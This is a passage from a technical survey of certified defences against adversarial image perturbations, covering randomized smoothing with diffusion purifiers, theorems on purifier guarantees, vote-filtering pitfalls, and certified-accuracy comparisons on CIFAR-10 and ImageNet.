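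Real images probably don't lie exactly on any such set. If every clean image is within a distance e of it, purifying the clean image and purifying the attacked image can each add as much as e, and the protected length falls to R/2 − e. Rounding to 8-bit values alone typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.06.

Projection onto a flat subspace has L = 1, because dropping some of a vector's components at right angles can't make it longer. It also ignores any change at right angles to the subspace, however large. For R = 0.64, the radius in the earlier example, the bounds are:

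| Purifier | Protected attack length | For R = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant L = 2 | R/L | 0.32 |
| Lipschitz constant L = 10 | R/L | 0.064 |
| Exact projection, clean image in the set | R/2 | 0.32 |
| Exact projection, clean image up to 0.1 from the set | R/2 − e | 0.22 |
| Projection onto a flat subspace | R within the subspace, no limit at right angles to it | 0.64 |

### Why a diffusion model's constant is hard to bound

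In one-shot denoising, if the defender scales the input by √ᾱ_t, the formula for the clean image simplifies to

x̂ = x − σ · ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · x, t)

If the noise predictor ε_θ has Lipschitz constant K, the purifier's constant is at most 1 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · K. This bound is never below 1, so it can't be used to prove that purification shrinks an attack. K is also hard to bound usefully for a large network, and the bounds multiply over many denoising steps.

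Measurements look much better. With fixed random numbers, diffusion purifiers kept only about 0.2 to 0.3 of a perturbation's length on average. If L were 0.25, a radius of 0.64 at the purified image would protect against attacks up to 2.56 on the original. But an average over the attacks tried gives no upper limit on L, because the pair of inputs that the purifier expands most may not have been measured.

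A toy example, also a derivation, shows how much the worst case and the typical case can differ. Suppose ordinary data consisted of only two images, 2 apart in L2 distance, and the purifier were a perfect one-shot denoiser for σ = 0.25. If an input lies a distance s from the midpoint towards one of the images, the denoised result lies at

tanh(s / σ²)

in the same direction. Near the midpoint, the output changes 1/σ² = 16 times as fast as the input. L is therefore 16, and the Lipschitz argument turns a radius of 0.64 into 0.04.

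The actual protection is far greater. After an attack of length 0.9 on one of the images, the purified result is only 0.08 from the original, and an attack has to reach about 0.98 before the result falls outside the radius of 0.64. The defender can prove this only because they know the positions of all the ordinary images. For photographs, the same calculation would require knowing the true distribution of the data.

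### Projection onto principal components

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) avoid this problem in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* by using a flat subspace. They take a random subset of the training images, find the p directions in which they vary most (the principal components), and make these the columns of a matrix U. The defence converts an incoming image x into a list of p numbers, Uᵀx. It then adds Gaussian noise to many copies of this list, multiplies each copy by U to turn it back into an image, and averages the classifier's confidences.

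If the smoothed classifier has a certified radius R at Uᵀx, its answer stays the same for every perturbation δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R

If R = 0.5, the certificate covers an attack that moves the image by 0.3 within the subspace and by 5 at right angles to it, even though the attack's total length is about ten times R. In the original space, the certified region is a cylinder, a p-dimensional ball extended without limit in all the discarded directions.

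The proof requires only that the columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which anyone can check. The images needn't lie in the subspace, so the defender can compute R for each input with the usual sampling. A diffusion model can't replace U in this proof because it isn't a linear projection. The method loses some image detail, and Pfrommer and colleagues generally fine-tune the classifier to compensate, so it isn't always training-free.

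With this purifier, adding noise before or after the projection produces the same distribution of votes. Adding noise ε to the full image and then projecting gives Uᵀ(x + ε) = Uᵀx + Uᵀε, and Uᵀε is Gaussian noise with the same σ in p dimensions. The linear projection keeps the ordinary certificate and adds protection in the discarded directions.

The projection doesn't increase the L2 radius for a given vote, because an attacker can stay inside the subspace. It may not help much against L-infinity attacks either. In photographs the first principal component is usually close to overall brightness, so raising every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 would make a change of L2 length 1.74 that lies almost entirely within the subspace.

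Pfrommer and colleagues measure the gain by the volume of the certified region inside the cube of possible images, and report volumes many orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier methods. In high dimensions, volume can make a small gain look large. Increasing the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% multiplies its volume by about 2 × 10¹³ but barely affects an attacker.

Their attack experiments are more informative. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, they found that attackers could fool unprotected classifiers using only directions that contribute nothing to accuracy. Projection provably prevents such attacks. They were partly responding to the failure of an earlier projection defence, which kept only an image's strongest frequency components. That defence had no proof, and an adaptive attack broke it.

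Pfrommer and colleagues know of one earlier method that reduces the input's dimension and gives a guarantee for general models. It passes the image through a learned encoder built from orthogonal layers and applies smoothing to the resulting short code. These layers don't expand distances, so the radius certified for the code also holds for the image. The method was mainly used to speed up smoothing, and its certificate is an ordinary ball with no extra protection in the directions the encoder discards.

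### DiffSmooth's distance bound

For diffusion models, Zhang and colleagues prove that the purified image probably stays within a certain distance of the original. Their first theorem covers an ideal, continuous reverse process that starts from an attacked image x + δ at the timestep matching noise level σ. With that timestep, their bound simplifies to

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + σ · C_η + (C/2) · ln(1 + σ²)

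with probability at least 1 − η. C_η is a limit on the length of a random Gaussian vector:

C_η = √(d + 2√(d · ln(1/η)) + 2 · ln(1/η))

The theorem assumes that the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, is at most C/2 in magnitude at every noise level. It also assumes that the data have a smooth density and a finite average squared length.

The bound could be used to certify a purify-first defence if its right-hand side were smaller than the certified radius at the clean image, because purification followed by voting would then probably preserve the label. However, for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and η = 1%, the middle term alone is 14.4.

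*Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* sets its noise level to the median distance between two images divided by √d. This gives 0.25 on CIFAR-10, so the median distance is about 13.9. A bound of 14.4 is larger than that, so it doesn't rule out that the purifier replaces the input with an unrelated image.

Lowering σ helps only at levels where the purifier does almost nothing. To bring the middle term below 0.5 on CIFAR-10, σ has to be below 0.009, or about 2.3/255. The first term also keeps the bound from falling below ‖δ‖, which is how far the input would be from the original if the purifier returned it unchanged. So the theorem limits how much harm purification can do but can't prove that it undoes any of the attack.

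The assumptions are also difficult to check. Even for normally distributed data, the score grows without limit away from the centre, so C can exist only if the inputs are confined to a bounded region. If the data lie close to a thin manifold, the score just beside it is very large at low noise levels, so C must also be very large. If the data lay exactly on the manifold, they would have no smooth density in the full space. A defender can measure a trained network's output at many points, but these measurements don't bound the true score everywhere.

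The second theorem concerns one-shot denoising. It compares the one-shot result x̂ with the average image that the ideal reverse process would produce from the same input, and bounds the difference by a multiple of the model's loss at that input. The printed proof drops a square when it converts the noise-prediction error into a distance. Keeping the square gives a simpler version:

distance ≤ σ · √(average of ‖ε − ε_θ‖²)

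The average is over all combinations of clean image and noise that could have produced the input. A perfect model predicts the average noise, so its one-shot result equals the average image. The right-hand side is still positive whenever two different clean images could have produced the input, because no model can predict which noise was present. The loss at a particular attacked image is also unknown, since training measures only the average loss over ordinary noisy images.

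DiffSmooth's published certificates come from its outer vote and don't depend on either theorem. The theorems explain why Zhang and colleagues expected a second round of noise around the purified image to work.

### The region that DensePure maps to the right label

Xiao and colleagues ask which attacked images an ideal purifier would return to the correct class. Under their formula, the reverse process is more likely to produce images that are both common and close to the input. They replace this random output with the single most probable image, which lets them describe exactly which inputs get the right label.

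Take a clean image x and an image x′ with a different label, a distance D apart. The purifier prefers x to x′ as long as the attack moves the input towards x′ by less than

D/2 + (σ²/D) · ln( p(x) / p(x′) )

where p is the data density. Each x′ therefore places a flat boundary between itself and x. The inputs on x's side of all these boundaries form a convex region around x. An input needn't return to the original image, only to some image of the same class, so the full safe region is the union of the convex regions around all images with that label.

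If the two images are equally common, the boundary lies halfway between them, as it would for an exact projection. Otherwise it lies closer to the less common one. With D = 2 and σ = 0.5, the boundary is at distance 1 from x when the densities are equal and 0.5 when x′ is about 55 times as dense. If x′ is about 3,000 times as dense, the boundary passes through x, and the purifier may replace a clean image with one from the wrong class. Across 3,072 dimensions, a difference of about 0.26% per dimension is enough to produce a factor of 3,000, so rare-looking images could easily be at risk.

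Lowering σ moves the boundary back towards the midpoint in this ideal model. The earlier compression measurements suggest that a real diffusion model run from a low noise level leaves most of the perturbation in place.

The theorem gives an exact region, but a defender can't calculate it for a photograph because that would require the density and label of every possible image. Xiao and colleagues also note that finding the largest ball inside the union is typically NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The largest ball inside one convex region is easier to find and gives a smaller but valid radius, though this too requires the true density.

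Another of their theorems connects the ideal purifier to a trained one. The KL divergence between the two purifiers' output distributions, a standard measure of difference, equals the error in the trained model's score estimate, added up over all noise levels from zero to the starting one. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of any label can differ between the two purifiers by at most √(KL/2). If the ideal purifier led to the correct label 70% of the time, a divergence below 0.08 would preserve the majority.

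The theorem as stated allows any weighting of the noise levels, but the equality can hold only for a particular weighting, because the weighting affects the error and not the KL divergence. The error is also an average over ordinary noisy images, so a model with a small error may be much less accurate on the attacker's image that the purifier starts from. The true score is unknown, and the usual training loss differs from the error by an unknown constant.

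DensePure itself votes over several samples. The winning label can differ from the label of the most probable image if one class has a single sharp peak in probability and another has more total probability. DensePure's certificates are noise-first, so these gaps in the theory don't affect them.

### A purifier without its own theorem

*Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* contains no theorem about its purifier. It argues that the distributions of noisy copies of clean and attacked images overlap, so the smoothing theorem applies to the whole system. This is correct because the noise is added before purification. The claim of certified robustness over "any norm-bounded threat models" depends on converting the L2 radius to other norms, and the resulting L-infinity radius is very small.

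The certificates are also only approximate, and come from just 100 noisy copies for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images.

A proof about the purifier might begin with the method's step-size rule, which assumes that near the current image the score points towards a single centre μ, as it would for a bell curve. Each step then moves the image 5% of the way to μ. Two inputs that share μ would get 5% closer at each step, and after ten steps 60% of their original distance would remain. By the Lipschitz argument, the protected radius would then increase to about 1.67R.

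This holds only while both inputs move towards the same centre. An attack could push the input to a place where the score points towards another image, and checking the score in a few places can't rule that out. The approximation was meant to set step sizes, and the published method doesn't use it as a guarantee.

### Guarantees from concentrated data

The proofs for diffusion models start from a particular purifier, whereas Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, start from the data and ask when a robust classifier can exist. They rescale the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1 and consider attacks with an L2 budget of ε.

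Their first theorem gives a necessary condition for robustness. If a classifier misclassifies at most a share ρ of inputs under attack, then for at least one class k, at least a share 1 − ρ of the data must lie in a very small set. The volume of that set is at most e^(−nε) times the volume of the region that the classifier labels k, where n is the number of dimensions and ε is the attack budget. If CIFAR-10 images are centred and rescaled to fit in the unit ball, a budget of 0.5 becomes about 0.018, so the set can occupy at most about 10⁻²⁴ of the region's volume.

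The proof removes a layer of thickness ε from the edge of the region, leaving only points that no attack can push out. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its edge, so the robustly classified images must lie in the very small volume that remains.

The second theorem also requires some separation between classes, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Suppose each class has a set containing all but a share ρ of its data, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of another class's set. Then some classifier is wrong on at most ρ + γ of inputs under attacks of length ε. It labels everything within ε of a class's set as that class, after removing the overlaps. This is close to purifying by exact projection and then classifying, but it tolerates a small overlap between classes.

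In one of their examples, two classes lie in a cube with sides of length 2, and each class fills a thin slab around its own flat surface. The slabs cross at right angles. No classifier can be robust near the crossing, but few points lie there. With very thin slabs and ε = 0.05, the theorem limits the error rate under attack to about 10%.

These theorems show that a robust classifier exists but don't give a general way to find one. A defender would need to know the sets for each class, and nobody knows these sets for photographs. The theorems also don't provide a radius for a particular input or a test for a diffusion model. They explain how projection defences can avoid the impossibility results discussed earlier, which apply to data spread more evenly through the space.

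Pal and colleagues obtain usable certificates in a more restricted setting where each class lies close to its own low-dimensional linear subspace. They assume that the training points lie exactly on these subspaces and are numerous enough to represent every other point on them. Their classifier's certified regions have flat faces, and the shape of each region depends on selected training points. Like the cylinders from principal components, these regions can extend much further in some directions than in others.

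On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method and randomized smoothing each certified some perturbations that the other couldn't, and Pal and colleagues combined them to cover both sets. A defender can measure how well training data fit a set of subspaces, and the fit is probably much better for simple digits than for varied photographs. The certificate applies to the new classifier, though, so it doesn't protect an existing one placed behind a diffusion model.

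### Discarding noisy copies instead of purifying them

A defender could keep only the noisy copies that already look acceptable and count their votes, instead of moving copies back towards ordinary data. Khilji and colleagues show that this invalidates the usual certificate, even though the noise is added before the filtering. The smoothing proof limits how fast the probability of a fixed event, such as "the copy passes the filter and gets label A", can change as the centre of the noise moves. But the share of label A among the surviving copies is that probability divided by the probability of passing the filter, which also changes as the centre moves.

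Suppose σ = 0.5, the filter discards nine copies in ten, and 90% of the survivors get label A. Putting 0.9 into the usual formula gives a radius of 0.64. But only 9% of all copies both survive and get label A, and 1% survive and get the other label. The valid radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B))

where s_A and s_B are shares of all the copies, including the discarded ones. With 0.09 and 0.01, R is about 0.25. Since the denominator is the same for both labels at any one centre, the defender can leave the predictions unchanged and correct only the radius.

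Khilji and colleagues give an exact counterexample in one dimension. With σ = 1, the filter keeps only copies below −1, which get one label, and copies above 1, which get the other. At −0.1, about 57.6% of the kept copies get the first label, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry, the majority label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The corrected formula gives exactly 0.1.

They also prove that no formula based only on σ and the label shares among the kept copies can fix this for arbitrary filters. For any majority short of unanimity and any distance, however small, some filter produces that majority even though the label changes within that distance. The usual radius remains valid if the kept copies form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. A filter that kept only realistic photographs would probably not meet this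 condition, because the midpoint between two photographs usually looks like a double exposure.

For some filters that aren't convex, a different condition gives a larger radius than the corrected formula. This condition limits how widely the surviving copies can spread in any direction, for every noise centre that the proof uses. Khilji and colleagues tested this on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Their filter measured each noisy copy along one direction, chosen using training images, and kept the copy if the value fell in either of two bands. They could prove that this filter meets the condition with σ = 0.25.

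| Certificate | Correct and certified at radius 0.2 | Correct and certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of all copies, with the filter | 725 | 0 |
| Limit on spread, with the filter | 892 | 381 |
| Ordinary smoothing, no filter | 948 | 529 |

Taking the filter's geometry into account recovered much of the lost certification, but using no filter was still better, even when both methods had the same number of model evaluations.

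The second experiment used the image version of AuditVotes, a published defence that keeps a noisy copy only if the classifier is more than 90% confident in its label. The released code calculated the radius from only the copies that were kept. At radius 0.5 and σ = 0.25, this gave an apparent certified accuracy of 60.07% on CIFAR-10. The corrected certificate gave 32.02%, while ordinary smoothing without the filter gave 39.17%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, the figures were 44.14%, 17.52% and 23.95%, respectively.

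To check whether the larger radii were wrong, Khilji and colleagues searched for label changes inside them on 128 images, chosen without looking at the model's output. They used fresh samples to confirm 12 changes, which occurred at 86% to 99% of the claimed radius. In a separate test of nine confidence thresholds, keeping every copy worked best.

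## Certification experiments on images

Certified accuracy always depends on how researchers calculate it, and AuditVotes is an extreme case. Most experiments with purifiers follow Cohen and colleagues' procedure and use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they differ in the classifier, its training data and the number of test images. These differences can affect certified accuracy more than the choice of purifier does.

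### The protocol

The experiments below use Cohen and colleagues' two-stage sampling, usually with 100 noisy copies of each image to choose a label and thousands of new ones to estimate that label's share of the votes. They allow a 0.1% chance that any one certificate is false, and most use noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

The number of images varies more. Carlini and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 from ImageNet, while Zhang and colleagues certified 500 from each. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* used 500 from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 1 percentage point with 10,000 images, 3 with 1,000, 4 with 500 and 10 with 100.

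Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate too high for security-critical uses. For a unanimous vote, the number of copies needed for a given radius grows with ln(1/α), where α is that chance, so reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies. This is a modest increase, although Hu and colleagues warn that lowering the chance takes many more copies.

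### Choosing the best noise level at each radius

Papers usually report the best noise level separately for each radius. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show how much this matters. The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

| Noise level | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
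| σ = 1.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Best at each radius | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

No single defence achieves every result in the bottom row. A defender who sets σ to 0.25 to get 71.1% at radius 0.5 can't certify any image at radius 1.0, because with 10,000 copies even a unanimous vote at that σ can't certify a radius above 0.80. The zeros therefore don't mean that attacks of that length succeed.

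The usual proof requires the same σ for every input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proved that σ may vary between inputs as long as it stays constant within the certified radius. Its defence takes one vote on which σ to use and another on the label. The certified radius is the smaller of the two votes' radii, and the error probabilities of the two votes are added together.

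Adapting the noise level σ to each image has so far certified fewer images than using σ = 0.5 for all of them, except at large radii. On CIFAR-10 with an unmodified classifier, the adaptive defence certified 41.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 7.6% at radius 1.5, compared with 49.5% and 11.2% for the fixed σ. The adaptive defence was ahead only from radius 1.75, where σ = 0.5 certifies nothing. On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 was also ahead up to radius 1.5. Fine-tuning the classifier raised the adaptive defence to 45.3% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, still below the fixed σ.

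Sun and colleagues also reran Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence and got lower figures. At σ = 0.25 they certified 57.0% of images at radius 0.5 and 35.3% at 0.75, compared with the published 63.0% and 45.3%. They used 10,000 copies per image instead of 100,000, which makes certification much harder at radius 0.75, where the limit is about 100 wrong votes in 100,000 but only three in 10,000. At radius 0.5 the limits are 2.1% and 1.8%, too similar to explain much of the gap. A difference of a few points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

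### Results from 2019 to 2025

The next table gives certified accuracy in percent at the best noise level for each radius, except for dual smoothing, which sets the noise level automatically. The rows up to 2023 are mainly of historical interest, though some of their figures are still higher than those from 2025. "Noise training" is Cohen and colleagues' method without a purifier, and dual smoothing is the adaptive defence with an unmodified label classifier.

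| Method and year | What the label classifier trains on | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 1.5 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, 2019 | Noisy images | 43.0 | 22.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 |
| Denoised smoothing, 2020 | Clean images | 41.0 | 19.0 | 33.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | – |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing, 2022 | Clean images | 63.0 | 32.1 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
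| The same, fine-tuned, 2022 | Clean, then denoised images | 65.5 | 35.5 | – | – | – | – |
| DiffSmooth, small classifiers, 2023 | Noisy images under attack | 62.8 | 41.2 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 39.6 | 31.0 |
| DiffSmooth, large classifier, 2023 | Noisy images | – | – | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 |
| Worst-case fine-tuning, 2025 | Clean, then denoised images | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |
| Dual smoothing, 2025 | Clean images | 41.3 | 19.9 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |

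*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* proposes worst-case fine-tuning. One-shot denoising leaves an error of σ times the difference between the true noise and the predicted noise, so the classifier receives images that differ slightly from those it was trained on. To address this, the method draws random noise for each training image and changes it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising. It then fine-tunes the classifier on the denoised image with the correct label.

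Most methods also reuse models that somebody trained earlier, sometimes on much more data than the test set provides:

| Method | Purifier | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing | A denoiser that the defender trains for each noise level | An existing classifier, with no extra data |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | An existing diffusion model for each dataset | For CIFAR-10, a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k; for ImageNet, the large BEiT model, also pretrained on extra data |
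| DiffSmooth, small classifiers | The same kind of diffusion model | Existing noise-trained networks, ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with no extra data |
| DiffSmooth, large classifier | The same kind of diffusion model | BEiT pretrained on ImageNet-22K, then fine-tuned on noisy images |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | The same kind of diffusion model | ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10; a pretrained BEiT-v2 model with 87 million parameters for ImageNet |
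| Dual smoothing | The same kind of diffusion model | The same types of classifier as diffusion denoised smoothing, plus a new network that chooses σ |

A defender can use diffusion denoised smoothing without training anything. The same is true of DiffSmooth with the two small classifiers, because other researchers had already published noise-trained versions of them. Every other method in the table requires the defender to train a denoiser, a classifier or a network that chooses σ.

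### How much the classifier contributes

On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 33.0% with denoised smoothing to 71.1% with diffusion denoised smoothing. When Zhang and colleagues ran diffusion denoised smoothing with ResNet-50 in place of BEiT, certified accuracy was 49.0%, so about 22 points of the gain came from the larger, better-trained classifier rather than the better purifier.

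CIFAR-10 results show a similar effect. At radius 0.5, diffusion denoised smoothing certified 63.0% with the vision transformer, 55.7% with a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, and 45.8% with a ResNet-110. Carlini and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage to its greater tolerance of the changes that noise and denoising leave in an image. Fine-tuning on denoised images can provide much of that tolerance. It raised the Wide-ResNet to 63.8%, slightly above the unmodified transformer, without any outside data.

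Carlini and colleagues beat every earlier defence, including those that train the classifier on noise, by 14 points at radius 0.5 on ImageNet. Part of that lead came from the classifier. On CIFAR-10, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* compares methods using ResNet-110 as the classifier for all of them. Diffusion denoised smoothing certified 45.2% at radius 0.5 and 23.0% at 1.0 without fine-tuning. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains on attacked noisy images and uses no purifier, reached 63.4% and 39.6% with extra data. SmoothAdv's own paper reports 57.6% and 38.3% without extra data.

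A defender who can train the classifier on noisy images therefore has little reason to prefer a purifier with an unmodified small classifier. The purifier is more useful when a strong classifier already exists and would be difficult to retrain.

Large radii need more noise, and at σ = 1.0 a diffusion model has to fill in much of the image. Carlini and colleagues suspect that this is why their method loses its lead at large radii. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, it certified 13.1% of images, while the best noise-trained defence in their comparison certified 23.4%.

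Fine-tuning on denoised images reduces this problem. On MNIST, the simplest of the three datasets, diffusion denoised smoothing scored lower than the best noise-trained methods at small radii but slightly higher at a radius of 1.25, with 89.0% against 88.3%. Worst-case fine-tuning raised its score at that radius to 92.0%.

### DensePure's extra votes

Zhang and colleagues write that DensePure, which votes over several purifications of each noisy copy, performs much better than diffusion denoised smoothing, but they leave DensePure out of their tables. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) compares the two on ImageNet, but at radius zero. Raising the number of DensePure's votes from one to five increased certified accuracy in that comparison but lowered clean accuracy.

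The inner vote, taken over several purifications of the same noisy copy, raises accuracy on images that a single purification usually gets right and lowers it on images that it usually gets wrong. Suppose there are two labels, σ is 0.5, and each purification leads to the correct label 70% of the time, whichever noisy copy it starts from. A vote over five purifications is then right 84% of the time, and the certified radius rises from 0.26 to 0.49. If each purification is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time. The inner vote can therefore enlarge certified radii without increasing the number of images classified correctly.

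### What 2025 and 2026 added

The 2025 results don't clearly improve on DiffSmooth. Worst-case fine-tuning has the highest ImageNet figures in the table at radii of 1.0 and above, but it leads DiffSmooth by at most 3 points, well within the margin of error for 100 images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* calls its results state of the art, but on ImageNet it compares them only with Carlini and colleagues' two versions. However, its ImageNet classifier is much smaller than DiffSmooth's, which makes the similar scores more impressive.

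On CIFAR-10, where both methods used ResNet-110, DiffSmooth did at least as well at radius 0.5 and worst-case fine-tuning did better at 1.0. With extra training data, DiffSmooth reached 65.6% at radius 0.5 and 43.6% at 1.0, which narrowed its deficit at 1.0 to 3 points. Each study certified 500 images, so this difference could also be due to chance.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reports 81.1% at radius 0.5 and 75.2% at 1.0 for a ResNet-110 with neither a purifier nor noise training. Its ImageNet figures are 58.2% and 46.5%. The method uses a linear approximation to predict how noise would change the classifier's output, then samples from the predicted distribution instead of classifying noisy copies.

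These figures probably describe the approximation better than the classifier. When the same study sampled real noisy copies for networks trained without noise, certified accuracy was 0.8% at radius 0.5 and only 8.4% at radius zero. The approximation's confidence bound covers errors from sampling the predicted distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the real votes. The accompanying theorem limits this difference only when noise changes the output only slightly, and its bound contains an unknown constant. The results therefore can't be ranked against certificates from real votes.

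### DiffSmooth: which steps help

Zhang and colleagues' headline result is an increase in certified accuracy from 36.0% to 53.0% at radius 1.5 on ImageNet. The 36.0% is for the same type of BEiT classifier, fine-tuned on noisy images, without purification or inner noise, at σ = 0.5. With the best noise level for this radius, it reaches 38.4%, so the gain is about 15 points rather than 17.

Zhang and colleagues' headline result on CIFAR-10 is an increase in certified accuracy from 42.8% to 59.2% at radius 0.5. This matches their tables, but it compares DiffSmooth with ordinary noise training, which is a weak baseline. SmoothAdv with extra data already reached 63.2%, and DiffSmooth raised this to 65.6%. Without extra data, DiffSmooth reached 51.2% at radius 0.75, slightly below the 52.4% of an ensemble of noise-trained classifiers. The claim that DiffSmooth beats every rival at every radius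 therefore holds on CIFAR-10 only with extra data.

Their ablations remove parts of the defence to test its steps more directly. The classifiers in the table are SmoothAdv versions of the two smaller networks, with extra data on CIFAR-10, and the noise-trained BEiT. All versions of the defence keep the outer noise and vote because the certificate requires them.

| Steps between outer noise and outer vote | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet ResNet-50, 1.0 | ImageNet ResNet-50, 1.5 | ImageNet BEiT, 1.0 | ImageNet BEiT, 1.5 |
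|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 63.2 | 39.4 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 51.8 | 38.4 |
| Purification, then classification | 55.0 | 37.4 | 29.6 | 23.8 | 43.8 | 31.8 |
| Purification, inner noise, then averaging | 65.6 | 43.6 | 48.2 | 39.6 | 63.2 | 53.0 |

For the smaller networks, the purification-only row reports the better of two noise-trained classifiers, so it may flatter that version.

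Purification alone lowered the certified accuracy of noise-trained classifiers in every column, probably because it removed the noise they were trained on. When inner noise was added, purification raised certified accuracy.

With ordinary noise training, σ = 0.5 and no purification, inner noise of 0.25 raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 only from 23.0% to 24.2% on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the same inner noise cut certified accuracy from 37.0% to 18.6%, and inner noise of 0.5 cut it to 1.2%.

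Nearly all of an ordinary classifier's certified accuracy comes from purification. The 0.8% result on CIFAR-10 came from a ResNet-110 without a purifier or noise training. Zhang and colleagues certified 45.8% at the same radius by putting a diffusion model in front of an ordinary ResNet-110. The two studies used different test procedures, but that can't plausibly account for a difference of 45 points.

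### Inner noise level and number of copies

More inner noise usually lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. With BEiT at σ = 1.0, raising the inner noise from 0.12 to 1.0 lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.0% to 47.4%, but raised it at radius 3.0 from 18.6% to 24.8%. This test doesn't isolate the effect of inner noise, because Zhang and colleagues also used a different classifier for each inner noise level, trained at that level.

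DiffSmooth's published result at each radius is the best of up to nine combinations of outer and inner noise, while most competing methods had only three noise levels. DiffSmooth therefore has more chances to benefit from luck in the 500 test images. The effect on the main result is small. A single BEiT setting, with outer noise of 0.5 and inner noise of 0.25, certifies 63.2% of the images at radius 1.0 and 52.8% at 1.5. The choice of setting matters more at radius 0.5, where this one certifies 71.8% and the reported best is 77.2%.

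Certified accuracy rose steadily as the number of inner copies increased from 1 to 21. Averaging more copies therefore helps beyond matching the noise that the classifier saw in training. But 21 inner copies also mean 21 times as many classifications. To see whether this explained the gain, Zhang and colleagues limited DiffSmooth to the same total number of classifications as diffusion denoised smoothing. On ImageNet with BEiT, the results were:

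| Outer copies × inner copies | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoised smoothing, 10,000 × 1 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| DiffSmooth, 2,000 × 5 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 40.1 | 34.9 |
| DiffSmooth, 1,000 × 10 | 76.2 | 60.6 | 40.3 | 34.3 |
| DiffSmooth, 500 × 20 | 75.0 | 59.6 | 40.3 | 31.9 |
| DiffSmooth without the limit, 10,000 × 21 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 |

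Most of the advantage at radii 0.5 and 1.0 remains, but at radius 1.5 the lead shrinks from 15 points to 2. This is because, at σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote among 2,000 outer copies can certify a radius of at most 1.35. The defence has to use σ = 1.0 to reach 1.5, and the base classifier makes more mistakes at that noise level.

The number of outer copies also limits the radius that can be certified on CIFAR-10. With extra data, DiffSmooth's certified accuracy at radius 0.75 was 53.8% with 10,000 outer copies and 49.2% with 5,000. At σ = 0.25, halving the copies lowers the largest certifiable radius from 0.80 to 0.748, just below 0.75.

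The two methods made the same number of classifications in this ImageNet test, but DiffSmooth purified each image at most 2,000 times, while the other method did so 10,000 times. Purification is by far the slowest step, so a comparison at equal running time would probably favour DiffSmooth more than this one does.

### Short votes and other attacks

These certified accuracies assume thousands of votes, which a system in everyday use would rarely take. Even if every noisy copy received the same vote, a defender using σ = 0.25 would need 301 copies to certify a radius of 0.5. Ten or so copies are enough for a quick answer, but they would certify a radius below 0.001.

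The theorem still guarantees that an attack inside the radius cannot change the label an unlimited vote would return, but the attack can leave that label only just ahead. If the label's share of the vote falls to 55%, it wins a majority of ten copies only about half the time. With ten copies, a system's accuracy under attack could therefore be far below its certified accuracy at 100,000 copies.

Certified accuracy also doesn't predict how defences rank against attacks longer than the certified radius. An image with a radius of 0.6 may resist an attack of length 2 or fail against one of length 0.61, and the tables count both cases the same. A defence that leads in L2 certificates may not lead at the standard L-infinity budgets, which allow much larger changes than these radii cover, so comparing defences at those budgets requires running attacks.

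## Attack experiments when the attacker knows the defence

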